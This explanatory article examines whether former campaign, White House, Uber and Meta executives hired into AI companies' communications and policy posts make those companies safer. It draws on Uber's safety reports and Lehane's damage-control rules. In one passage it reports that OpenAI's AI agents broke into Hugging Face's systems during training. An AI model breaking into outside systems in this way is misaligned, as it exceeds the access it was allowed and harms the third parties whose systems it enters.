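# Communications and policy executives at AI companies: the Meta precedent and the limits of oversight by insiders

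## The jobs and who holds them

Communications and policy executives are the senior staff who handle an AI company's dealings with the press, the public, legislators and regulators. In 2025 and 2026 the leading developers filled many of these posts with people who had made their names in election campaigns, in the White House, at Uber and Airbnb, and at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. People disagree about whether such executives make a company safer or mainly protect its reputation and its freedom from rules. Much of the disagreement depends on what the jobs involve, because executives can change a company's conduct only through the decisions their jobs let them make or influence.

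### What each function can decide

Communications staff settle what the company says, to whom and when. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the first chief communications officer was Hannah Wong, whose remit ran from media relations and internal messaging to events, brand design and social media, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). Nothing on that list is a power over what the company builds. It does carry a say in how much the public learns when something goes wrong. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, found a foreign government using Claude to automate a cyberattack, and published a blog post about it. Most PR teams would have buried such a crisis, in the judgement of Axios' *Scoop* (2025). (The same article describes a brand team at work on presenting Claude as the responsible AI tool, so candour and marketing pointed the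 same way, and the episode is poor evidence of what the team would do if they diverged.)

The global affairs department, which some companies call public policy, handles lobbying and other dealings with governments, legislators and regulators. Its staff choose which bills the company supports and which amendments it requests. Although they don't set the tests that a new model must pass, they may help determine which tests the law requires of every developer. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI has influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York. The department's work extends well beyond safety. The agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June covers frontier models, the protection of young people, education, the workforce, deepfakes, data centres and energy. Some companies also have a corporate affairs post, which usually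 combines communications with policy or public engagement.

Lawyers tell the other executives what statutes and contracts allow, run the company's litigation and draft its employment terms, including what departing staff may say in public. Executives can formally reject legal advice, but one who overrules a written opinion that a product is unlawful takes a personal risk, so a general counsel's objection carries more weight than a press officer's. Legal and policy roles overlap. Anthropic hired Jeffrey Bleich, a former diplomat, as general counsel in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push*, 2025). He has since become the company's international special envoy, and Elena Leichty, an in-house lawyer there since 2023, has replaced him as general counsel (Legal Business, *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*).

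Governance means the bodies above management. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, sits above it. Zico Kolter chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says governs safety and security practices across the whole organisation. The committee's remit includes model releases. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Members of these bodies don't write press releases or meet senators on the company's behalf, but they can replace the people who do.

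The argument here depends on the difference between advising on a decision and owning it. The owner makes the decision and answers for the result, while an adviser gives a view that the owner may ignore. Suppose a company is about to release a model and its testers have found something worrying. The head of global affairs may warn that Congress would react badly to an accident, and the head of communications may say that a delay would look weak a month after a rival's launch. Both are advisers here. The chief executive, or whoever holds the release decision, can overrule either of them, and a board committee with authority over releases can overrule the chief executive. But the two advisers do own the decisions about what the company tells the public about the worrying result and whether it lobbies against a bill that would have made it publish that result. Their jobs therefore carry power,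 mostly over how the company deals with the public and government.

### Safety culture

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organisation raise, hear and act on dangers. The term comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group's 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

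The group's 1992 reassessment of Chernobyl illustrates the idea. Its first account had mostly blamed the operators, who ran a test with protective systems switched off. The later account gave more weight to the reactor's design and to an unheeded warning. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, had found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. The engineers spoke up and the designers knew about the flaw, but the designers neither fixed it in time nor made sure that operators elsewhere understood it.

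Outsiders cannot observe a company's habits directly, but they can look for signs of them. One is whether staff report problems and what happens to the reports. The number of reports is ambiguous, since a rise may mean more danger or more candour, and a count of zero in a large organisation is more likely to mean that staff are keeping quiet than that nothing is wrong. Another sign is whether the company ever delays or withdraws a product, at real commercial cost, because of something its own staff found. Perhaps the most telling is how the company treats those who speak up, since their colleagues watch and draw conclusions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, makes some of this easier to see. It protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires high-revenue developers to report on their standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Dastin (2026), in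 *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

When a company announces a new executive with an impressive title, outsiders cannot yet tell whether the post is a real safeguard or symbolic compliance. Symbolic compliance means adopting a post, policy or committee that looks like a safeguard but does not change decisions.

### The office-holders in December 2026

Chris Lehane leads global affairs at OpenAI. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House and on Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign, and later ran policy and communications at Airbnb. For most of 2026 he also ran OpenAI's communications, because Wong left in January and the company took ten months to find a successor. It offered the job to Jill Hazelbaker of Uber in the spring. She turned it down, but accepted in the autumn and was due to start in early December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker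 to lead communications*).

Hazelbaker's title, chief corporate affairs officer, suggests a job that combines communications and policy, but OpenAI's description is narrower. A spokesperson said the new role goes beyond a typical communications chief's and includes reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and work to build public trust (Constantin, 2026, *'Most profound shift of our lifetime': Jill Hazelbaker joins OpenAI*). The list does not include lobbying, although Hazelbaker had led both policy and communications at Uber. By this description, the job is largely reputation management, which aims to change what outsiders think of a company whether or not its conduct changes. A company that told the public more about its failures would also need someone to communicate them, so this is not a criticism of Hazelbaker.

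Two further OpenAI posts are new. Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy in January 2026, a role that her former law firm, Jenner & Block, described as newly created. She had been chief of staff to Gavin Newsom, the governor who signs or vetoes California's AI bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, arrived in July to lead a team called Strategic Futures. The team studies the risks of the most advanced models, their effects on jobs, and how AI labs should fit together with governments and society, according to Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Ball described a frontier lab as a new kind of institution and the job as a chance to shape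 it. He aims to influence the company's conduct, but the post as described is advisory.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, giving up a seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. He leads policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide, according to Anthropic's announcement. Of the people discussed here, he was perhaps the most closely involved in shaping AI regulation from outside the industry. A 2025 study that he co-led informed SB 53, Dastin reported. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's first communications hire, became its first chief communications officer in November 2025. Her communications and brand team had tripled within the year to about 80 people.

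| Post | Holder | Earlier career | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of global affairs | Chris Lehane | Clinton White House; Gore campaign; Airbnb | – |
| OpenAI, chief corporate affairs officer | Jill Hazelbaker | John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign; Google; Snap; Uber from 2015 | Greg Brockman, president |
| OpenAI, vice president of global policy | Ann O'Leary | Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign; chief of staff to Governor Newsom; Jenner & Block | – |
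| OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer |
| Anthropic, chief global affairs officer | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Obama White House; California Supreme Court; president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Daniela Amodei, president |
| Anthropic, chief communications officer | Sasha de Marigny | Stripe; Thrive Capital | Daniela Amodei, president |

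(A dash means no confirmed reporting line.)

Reporting lines affect whether a warning directly reaches the person responsible for a decision. At OpenAI, the reporting line for the communications post has changed several times. In 2024 Wong reported to Sam Altman, the chief executive. When Wong's departure became known in December 2025, the interim lead was to report to the chief marketing officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). Lehane then took over the team, and Hazelbaker now reports to Brockman. Hazelbaker is formally one step further from the top than Wong was, but this may not be a demotion in practice, since Brockman had by August become more involved at every level of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

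The other two large American developers fit this pattern less closely. Google DeepMind is part of Google, where Kent Walker, the president of global affairs and a former federal prosecutor, oversaw both policy and legal work for the whole company as of 2025. The lab's most prominent public voice was its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who was stepping down in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). At SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's company xAI, Musk does much of the public speaking himself. Reporters who wrote to xAI's press address in 2025 received an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

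### From Meta to the AI companies

None of the six people in the table came from Meta, but other people did, and the hiring began early. Anna Makanju, who led OpenAI's global affairs before Lehane, had worked on technology regulation at Facebook after eight years in the Obama administration, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. The most senior arrival was Fidji Simo, who ran the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021 and then the grocery delivery company Instacart, before joining OpenAI in 2025 as chief executive of applications. At one point two-thirds of the organisation reported up to Simo, according to Hinchliffe's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026). Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, had spent about a decade at Meta before moving to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

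By the autumn of 2025, about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn had previously worked for Meta, roughly 20% of a staff of about 3,000. The Information, a technology news site, made that count for its article *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, which also reported that the former Meta employees had their own channel on the company's internal chat system. At her first all-hands meeting, Simo told staff that she did not want to redo her time at Meta, but this did not reassure everyone there.

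The 20% figure covers all of OpenAI's staff, including engineers, and a company that suddenly has to serve hundreds of millions of users will hire from the few that have done so before. Many of OpenAI's staff gained their experience at Meta, but the figure does not show that they brought Meta's priorities with them, or that they hold the posts where those priorities would matter most.

Several of the most senior executives have also left their posts. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Simo went on medical leave in April 2026. She gave up the full-time post in July and stayed on as an adviser. Rouch left the marketing post, also for health reasons. Brockman took over many of Simo's responsibilities, and some went to Kwon and to the finance chief, Sarah Friar.

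Other former Meta employees have joined in more junior roles or in other departments. Arvind KC, who previously held a senior role at Meta, became OpenAI's chief people officer in February, according to the company's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026). In September, Caulder Harvill-Childs left Meta's public policy staff to run OpenAI's state policy work across the Southeast. Anthropic has also hired former Meta staff, though less visibly. Antonia Sanda, its communications lead for Australia and New Zealand, held a similar post at Meta before spending four years at another company, according to exchange4media's *Anthropic names Antonia Sanda as ANZ communications lead* (2026).

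By December 2026, Meta mattered more to the question as a precedent than as a source of people. It had well-connected policy chiefs for years before the AI companies did, and that record is long enough to examine.

### Why the hiring sped up in 2026

One cause was that states were acting on AI while Congress had not passed a general AI law. According to Curi, OpenAI responded by trying to get large states to adopt similar rules that would then serve as a national standard. That strategy needs people who know particular statehouses. OpenAI bought access to both parties by hiring Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, and Jessica Schumer at the same time. Schumer, who was hired to cover the Northeast, was chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate.

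The midterm elections of November 2026 added to the pressure, since opposition to new data centres had become one of the campaign's main issues. OpenAI announced Hazelbaker's appointment on election day. Planned stock listings also mattered, because a company about to sell shares has to explain its risks to investors as well as to voters. According to Constantin, Brockman has said that OpenAI should be ready to go public in 2027. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* reported in the spring that Anthropic was expected to file in October 2026.

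Anthropic's most urgent problem was the federal government. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company's technology after a dispute over military uses, and the administration had temporarily barred the company from selling its most capable models to foreigners. Dastin reported that Cuéllar's task included finding common ground with the Trump administration.

Safety incidents would be the most important explanation for these hires, but the dates only partly support it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during training. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left a few weeks earlier. But O'Leary had joined in January, OpenAI had first approached Hazelbaker in the spring, and Ball's appointment became public in June, so the incident can't be why the jobs were created. It may have made OpenAI keener to fill the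 communications post, and may help explain why the company came back to Hazelbaker after she had already refused.

Motives at the time of hiring don't determine what people do in the job. Sarah Yager, OpenAI's human rights lead, at first suspected that the post was a PR stunt, but has since described some early success in influencing the safety of the technology (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*). That is Yager's own assessment, and outside observers of such appointments fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that experienced outsiders make an AI company safer, because they know how governments and large firms fail and can get founders to take a danger seriously before it becomes a scandal. Critics hold that these executives mainly protect the company, because their skill is in changing what the public believes and what the law requires, and they can do both without the company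 changing its conduct. Others think the choice of person matters much less than formal powers: who can stop a release, who can dismiss the chief executive, and what the law compels the company to do.

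## The case that experienced outsiders make AI companies safer

Supporters of these appointments argue that an AI company needs people who have seen large institutions go wrong. Anthropic made this argument when Chris Liddell joined its board. Liddell had been finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Daniela Amodei said Anthropic wanted that kind of judgement and experience on its board as AI's effect on society grew. When Dean Ball joined OpenAI, Jason Kwon told Axios that Ball had thought seriously about "the biggest questions frontier labs need to get right".

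Companies usually praise the people they hire, so these remarks are weak evidence. To be worth testing, the argument needs an explanation of how someone who never works on a model could make it safer. There are four plausible mechanisms.

### How experience could change conduct

An experienced executive can tell engineers early what the public and the law will not accept. A team that has spent months on a feature tends to judge it by whether it works. A former judge or campaign manager may notice that parents will hate it or that it is illegal in Illinois, and changes are much easier to make before the release than after. In July 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what they were. An executive who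 could predict officials' objections might have persuaded the engineers to make those changes sooner.

Another possible benefit is faster disclosure. A company that discovers a failure has reasons to keep quiet, and people who have never been through a scandal may underestimate how often the facts come out anyway. Prompt disclosure protects people by letting other developers look for the same flaw and users take precautions. Lindsey Held, then OpenAI's head of public relations, told Axios in 2024 that the company aimed to be "forthright about our safety work". Forlini reported that by the time OpenAI hired Hazelbaker, critics were complaining that it wasn't transparent enough. On this view, the long vacancy in the communications post was a small safety problem.

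Seniority also makes it easier to contradict a founder. A young engineer who calls a launch reckless may risk their career and a lot of unvested shares, while people as established as Cuéllar and Hazelbaker could resign without much fear for their future. This may be the most valuable of the mechanisms but also the hardest to observe, because an executive who talks a founder out of something in private usually leaves no public trace.

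Finally, global affairs staff can negotiate rules that bind competitors. Suppose a safety test would delay every new model by two months. A developer that runs the test alone loses customers to a rival that skips it, but if the law requires both to run it, neither falls behind. So even a company that wants the test needs someone who can persuade a legislature to require it. Cuéllar said on joining Anthropic that "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) similarly argued that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, not any single company. Neither statement commits its company to a particular rule, and a good negotiator can also weaken a bill.

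### Uber before and after 2017

Uber is a good test of these claims because Hazelbaker worked there for 11 years under two very different chief executives, and litigation has since exposed many of the company's internal documents.

When Hazelbaker arrived in 2015, co-founder Travis Kalanick still ran the company, according to Constantin. By February 2017 Uber had a very bad reputation. Fortune (2017) listed reported privacy violations, threats to dig up dirt on journalists, fines for insufficient background checks on drivers, and its handling of sexual assault charges. That summer Uber faced allegations in London that it had failed to tell the police about six sexual assaults and three other offences. Fortune (2017) reported that in one case Uber allegedly kept the driver on, and the driver then committed a more serious sexual assault on another passenger. London's transport regulator, which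 was deciding whether to renew Uber's licence, called the alleged failure "totally unacceptable".

Hazelbaker, an experienced head of policy and communications, had thus been in the job for about two years without any visible improvement in the company's conduct. She may have argued against some of it in private, but if so, her standing with the founder wasn't enough to change it.

Kalanick stepped down in 2017, and Dara Khosrowshahi, who had run the travel company Expedia, replaced him. Uber had already hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate how it worked, and Khosrowshahi used Holder's recommendations as a guide. Tony West, who had worked with Holder in the Obama Justice Department, became chief legal officer. Holder and West are better examples for the optimistic view than Hazelbaker is, because both came from outside and had a direct say in the company's conduct,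 Holder through his mandate to investigate and West through its legal decisions.

One early reform at Uber was costly. In 2018 the company stopped forcing people with sexual misconduct claims into private arbitration and let them sue in open court. More than 3,000 lawsuits followed, according to *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*, a New York Times investigation (Steel, 2025). Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, has said the company knew at the time that it might be inviting mass litigation. Uber has fought the cases hard, subpoenaing plaintiffs' relatives and seeking their medical records. But a company that cared only about its image would hardly have given up arbitration, which kept such claims out of the news.

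### The 2019 safety report

Uber's other major reform was to publish, in December 2019, a count of the deaths and serious sexual assaults reported in connection with its US trips. West (2019), in *Uber Delivers U.S. Safety Report*, acknowledged that most companies avoid the subject because it invites bad headlines, and argued that secrecy makes nobody safer. Preparing the report took 21 months. There was no standard way to classify reports of sexual misconduct, so Uber developed one with the National Sexual Violence Resource Center and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Its 21 categories range from staring to rape, and any company may use it. The Resource Center then reviewed how Uber had applied the categories, and the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, evaluated the process.

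Uber published figures only for the five most serious categories. It received 2,936 such reports in 2017 and 3,045 in 2018, according to DW. The number of trips rose from 1 billion to 1.3 billion, so the average rate fell by 16%. Over the two years, 464 of the reports were of rape, classified as non-consensual sexual penetration.

Campaigners against sexual violence welcomed Uber's *2017-2018 US Safety Report* (2019), and some called on other companies to copy it. Their praise is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the endorsers included the heads of RALIANCE and the National Network to End Domestic Violence, and the report lists both organisations among those that a $5 million Uber programme supported. The timing is also a reason to give Uber slightly less credit. It had promised the figures in 2018 but released them only after its stock market listing in 2019, and by then lawmakers,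 advocacy groups and customers were all pressing for them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) noted.

Uber's second report, for 2019 and 2020, listed 3,824 incidents, at a rate 38% below that of the first. The pandemic may explain some of the drop, since demand for rides fell by as much as 80% (Fortune, 2022). By 2022 the annual count was down to 1,637, which was 44% lower than in 2017. Uber attributes the decline to its safety work, which probably explains some of it. But Steel found that reports of serious assaults rose again between 2023 and 2024. Uber had still not published figures for that period by the summer of 2026.

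The report is also a modest example of a standard spreading to competitors. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, and HopSkipDrive, a smaller ride company, both use the same 21 categories, according to GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office. But the standard is voluntary, because no federal rule requires ride companies to publish anything about assaults, and a company whose executive can negotiate industry-wide rules may not want them. Uber has lobbied against proposed state laws that would require stronger safety measures, as Congresswoman Dingell (2026) complained in a letter to Khosrowshahi.

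### The 400,000 reports

In August 2025 Steel reported from sealed court records that 400,181 Uber trips in the United States between 2017 and 2022 had led to a report of sexual assault or sexual misconduct, or about one every eight minutes. Uber's three safety reports for the same years had disclosed 12,522.

The two figures measure different things. Uber's classification defines sexual assault as physical or attempted physical contact of a sexual nature without consent, including trying to touch someone's shoulder in a romantic way. Sexual misconduct involves no contact, and ranges from leering and flirtatious remarks to indecent exposure and threats of assault. The 12,522 reports, which Uber's auditors had checked, cover only the five most serious categories of assault. The 400,000 reports cover all 21 categories and are mostly unaudited, so they include mistakes and some false complaints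 from people who wanted a refund. Nilles (2025), in *Uber's record on safety is clear*, replied that the vast majority of the 400,000 concerned non-physical behaviour, and that even all of them together amounted to 0.006% of 6.3 billion trips.

Nilles was defending an employer, but Lyft's figures are a rough independent check. In May 2026 Lyft published its counts for the other 16 categories, which Uber has not done.

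| Reports | Uber, 2017–2022 | Lyft, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Five most serious categories of assault | 12,522 | 1,752 |
| Other sexual assault | not published | 6,720 |
| Sexual misconduct without contact | not published | 68,651 |
| All categories | 400,181 | 77,445 |

(Uber's total counts trips with a report. Lyft's includes 322 reports that fall outside the three rows above it.)

Lyft had about 43 other reports for every report in the five most serious categories, and Uber had about 31. The comparison is crude because the years and how the reports were checked differ, but it suggests that Uber's total is roughly what a large ride company should expect if it counts everything down to staring, not that Uber was hiding hundreds of thousands of rapes.

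But the Lyft figures also count against Uber. Lyft had 6,720 reports of sexual assault outside the five published categories, nearly four times as many as inside them. If the same is even roughly true of Uber, its safety reports left out most of the assaults reported to it. Nilles told the Times that about 75% of the 400,181 reports were "less serious", which leaves about 100,000 that were not, or eight times the number disclosed. Uber's reason for stopping at five categories was that staff classify the others less consistently. That is a fair reason to publish the others with a warning, but a weaker one for leaving them out now that Lyft has published its own.

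Uber's executives also chose to leave out facts that passengers could have used. Internal research had found that attacks cluster late at night, at weekends and near bars. According to Steel, one presentation warned that revealing the trends by day and time could have "serious business implications", including fewer users at busy hours. Nilles says the company left them out because it feared pushing people into driving drunk or walking home. Some employees thought the first report played down the problem, and Tracey Breeden, who was in charge of women's safety, refused to take part in its publicity.

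The 2019 report was a real and unusual disclosure, but the company also edited it to protect the business. People who are good at disclosure know which facts inform the public and which reassure it.

### When legal and political caution delays a safety measure

The same documents weaken the hope that people who understand law and politics will push engineers towards safety. At Uber, the technical staff had often already found a safety measure that worked, but legal or political worries held it back.

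Cameras are one example. Soon after becoming chief executive, Khosrowshahi proposed cheap cameras that would record every trip by default, and in 2017 employees concluded that the plan was feasible, cost-effective and likely to reduce misconduct. Uber decided against requiring them, largely because it classifies its drivers as independent contractors. A company that makes contractors install equipment starts to look like their employer, and employers owe minimum wages and benefits. (Nilles says that privacy and practical difficulties mattered just as much.)

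Uber also found that matching women passengers with women drivers made trips much safer for both. It introduced the option in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but held it back in the United States, where it feared a political backlash and estimated that discrimination lawsuits and other claims could cost more than $100 million. Executives approved an American pilot for November 2024, then postponed it days after Trump won the election. An internal document read, "This is not the right environment to launch." Uber announced the pilot in July 2025.

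Uber did adopt a third measure, though slowly. It built software that scores the risk of each possible pairing of driver and passenger, and in a 2018 trial in Los Angeles the software correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults on the basic service. By 2022 Uber was using it across the country. Nilles credits it with a 10% cut in the rate of reported assault and misconduct.

The discrimination claims and the backlash were real possibilities, but the people who weighed these risks were assessing danger to Uber, which only sometimes coincides with danger to passengers. An AI company's policy staff could just as easily warn that a safety feature will annoy the White House.

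The courts have not settled whether Uber took too little care. In February 2026, a federal jury in Arizona ordered the company to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said a driver had raped her in 2023 (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026). The jury held Uber liable because the driver had acted as its apparent agent. It rejected claims that Uber had been negligent about safety or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026).

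### What caused the reform?

In July 2022 a leak of internal documents known as the Uber Files revived Uber's old scandals. The Guardian had received the documents and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Fortune (2022) reported that the documents described how Uber had defied taxi laws as it expanded into nearly 30 countries, and showed that it had used a "kill switch" to keep electronic evidence from the authorities.

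Hazelbaker, who had joined Uber before Khosrowshahi took over, wrote the company's reply. She admitted the company's mistakes without making excuses. Her main argument was that Uber had since become a different company, in which 90% of employees had joined after Khosrowshahi took over.

Hazelbaker (2022), in *Statement on the ICIJ Investigation*, also supplied good evidence for the main objection to the optimistic view, that appointing respected executives may be a result of reform and not its cause. She wrote that public scrutiny, lawsuits, government investigations and the dismissal of senior executives were "exactly why Uber hired a new CEO", and she credited him with the changes. She did not credit her own work as head of communications. That work was broadly the same before and after 2017, and the company's conduct changed when it replaced its chief executive. This is about as close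 to a controlled comparison as a single company is likely to provide, but it isn't conclusive, since Khosrowshahi may have listened to her more than Kalanick did.

Improvement after experienced outsiders arrive may also be regression to the mean. Companies often recruit them after a terrible year, and the next year is usually better whoever works there.

Outside pressure doesn't fully explain Uber's report, though. Many companies face lawsuits and hostile legislators without publishing a count of the assaults on their customers. Pressure forced Uber to act, but people inside the company chose to publish a report with a shared classification and outside reviewers. According to West, the work began when Khosrowshahi called a dozen executives together. West, who had prosecuted sex crimes, presented the result, and he doesn't mention Hazelbaker in his account. This supports a narrower version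 of the optimistic view. Experienced outsiders can turn pressure into something useful when the chief executive wants them to, and they seem to do it best in jobs where they make decisions about conduct.

Even then, the improvement may not extend to the company's business model. Mark MacGann, the whistleblower behind the Uber Files, said in 2022 that Uber had done well but was still spending tens of millions fighting laws that would give its drivers basic social protection, according to Fortune (2022).

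The most persuasive evidence that an executive had caused a reform would be a costly change that the executive demanded, in a dated document, before any court, regulator or newspaper did. Such documents rarely surface without litigation. Internal communications revealed Breeden's dissent, but they show that Breeden argued for candour and lost.

Comparing companies under the same pressure would also help. Uber and Lyft both face assault lawsuits, and both at first refused to give GAO any figures beyond those in their safety reports. Lyft then published its remaining categories, but Uber did not. Their shared pressure can't easily explain this difference, so a researcher could learn a good deal about the influence of individuals by finding out who argued for publication at Lyft and who argued against it at Uber.

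An executive's departure can also help test whether a practice depended on that person. Uber has said it will publish its next safety report by the end of 2026, just after Hazelbaker's move to OpenAI. If a practice ends when its supposed champion leaves, that person probably mattered. A practice that continues is harder to interpret, because the champion may have made it last or it may never have depended on them, and only the internal record could show which.

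It is too early to judge Hazelbaker's influence at OpenAI. An incident report required by California's SB 53 would be weak evidence of it. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed a failure it could have kept secret, without being legally required to and before a journalist had the story.

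## The case that they mainly protect the company

Critics of these appointments argue that even a decent and thoughtful executive will mostly protect the company, because of how companies choose such people, judge their work and place them in the organisation.

### How the jobs shape the people in them

A company hiring a head of global affairs looks at what the candidates have won. Lehane's best-known corporate victories before OpenAI were over rules his employers disliked. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky quotes Emilie Choi, chief operating officer of Coinbase, as saying that crypto was "on the brink of extinction" in the United States until Lehane helped. This record is good evidence that Lehane can get a company what it wants, but no evidence about whether he would notice if it wanted the wrong thing.

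OpenAI's change of policy chief in 2024 fits this account. Anna Makanju had spent much of her time explaining ChatGPT to politicians, and a former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that she was "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety. Lehane was a crisis specialist who had advised Sam Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He joined the company early the next year, and by August he had replaced Makanju as head of policy, with responsibility for handling the much greater opposition OpenAI then faced.

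Critics argue that an executive's left-wing politics are no safeguard against putting the company's interests first. When Airbnb hired Lehane, Capital & Main (2015) wrote that companies like it hired Democrats when they wanted "a progressive veneer on a capitalist agenda".

Communications and policy executives also have incentives to protect the company. Everyone can see whether a bill passed or last week's coverage was good, but nobody can see which accidents were prevented. Suppose a policy chief persuades the chief executive to accept a strict testing law, and three years later the law catches a dangerous model at another company. The policy chief will get little credit, and colleagues will have spent those years complaining about the cost of the tests. Getting the testing clause deleted would have saved the company money immediately.

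These executives handle information passing between the company and outsiders. Communications staff approve much of what the company releases. Uber's safety reports, for example, left out the hours when attacks were most common. Policy staff also tell the leadership what outsiders think, so a founder may first hear of a danger as a problem with a senator or a newspaper, and ask staff to solve that problem rather than address the danger itself.

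This last step has the least evidence. In 2024 some OpenAI researchers publicly supported a California safety bill, SB 1047, that the company opposed. A former employee complained to Lapowsky that the policy team was attacking bills "that people actually supported". But Jason Kwon had told staff they were free to sign the letter supporting the bill, so the leadership knew about the disagreement and opposed the bill anyway. That is a different failure from staff views being filtered out before they reach the leadership.

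The selection argument also fits some executives better than others. Cuéllar's record was that of a judge and scholar whose work had informed a safety law, and a company that only wanted to win fights could have found a better fighter. (A critic might answer that Anthropic was buying respectability, but then almost any hire would confirm the theory.)

### Ten rules for surviving a scandal

In 2012 Lehane published his method in *Masters of Disaster*, written with Mark Fabiani and Bill Guttentag. They set out ten "commandments" for what they call "the black art of damage control". Fabiani had worked with Lehane in the White House, where they helped lead the team of lawyers who represented the Clintons during Ken Starr's investigation. Guttentag, a film-maker, taught a course on damage control with Lehane at Stanford. The book's title is a nickname that VanderMey (2014), in *A Fortune book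 spoiler*, traces to a 1996 Newsweek profile.

In the book, something is a crisis if it endangers the trust of the audiences that a person or organisation needs to survive and thrive. This test counts a false rumour that investors believe as a serious crisis, but does not yet count a dangerous flaw that no outsider has noticed.

The prologue's examples have the same slant. Goldman Sachs appears as a company that mastered its disaster after 2008, and Enron as one of the losers that lacked "what it took to survive the crisis". But Enron collapsed because its accounts were fraudulent, and better damage control would only have let the fraud continue longer.

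The rules, listed in Throughline Group's *The Ten Commandments Of Damage Control* (2013), are more respectable than this suggests. The first is full disclosure, because everything that can come out will, and gradual revelations cause most of the lasting damage. Others call for giving detailed and accurate answers, telling the story early, admitting what you don't know, and saying how you will fix the problem. At Stanford, Lehane and Guttentag used Mitt Romney's tax returns as a warning. Romney resisted publishing them for months, and the issue came to define him as the Wall Street candidate, according to Stanford GSB (2012). A company that followed this advice would admit its failures sooner than most companies do, which is probably the best safety argument for having Lehane at OpenAI.

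The reason given for candour is that a company does better to disclose a fact that reporters will find anyway. That reason is much weaker for a worrying test result that a dozen employees have seen, all of them bound to confidentiality, because it may never come out. Yet the public needs candour even more in such a case. Each rule also comes with a limit, and the limit on detailed answers is that "you are not in a confessional".

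The seventh rule, "Respond with Overwhelming Force", which critics like to quote, advises choosing a simple message and repeating it to the people who matter, which is milder than its title suggests. The last two rules are the aggressive ones. One advises exposing opponents' real agenda, but with "no civilian casualties". The other advises going after opponents who misrepresent you and damaging their reputation while protecting your own, but only when you have them "dead to rights".

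Lehane gave the advice on exposing opponents more bluntly in a talk at Amherst College, which Lapowsky quotes. He said that people "taking shots at you" should have to pay "some type of price", at least by having their identity, motives and interests made public. When his interviewer summed this up as fighting back and making it hurt, Lehane agreed. Only the book's last rule is limited to opponents who misrepresent you. Its advice to expose motives, like Lehane's remarks in the talk, covers critics in general, including accurate ones.

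This is a problem for safety because a critic's motives have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. If a rival funded a report that an AI system helps people make weapons, readers should know who funded it and whether the claim is true. A campaign about the funding can easily draw all the attention away from the claim. People who know Lehane saw his style in the subpoenas OpenAI served on non-profit critics in 2025, though the company says its lawyers were in charge of them.

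### From the White House to crypto

Lehane has used the same method for very different clients. In the Clinton White House, he worked to discredit the president's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal, and Lapowsky credits him with the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy". He was then Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 campaign. Fortune (2015) reports that he later consulted for Lyft, AT&T and Tom Steyer, a billionaire who campaigns on climate change.

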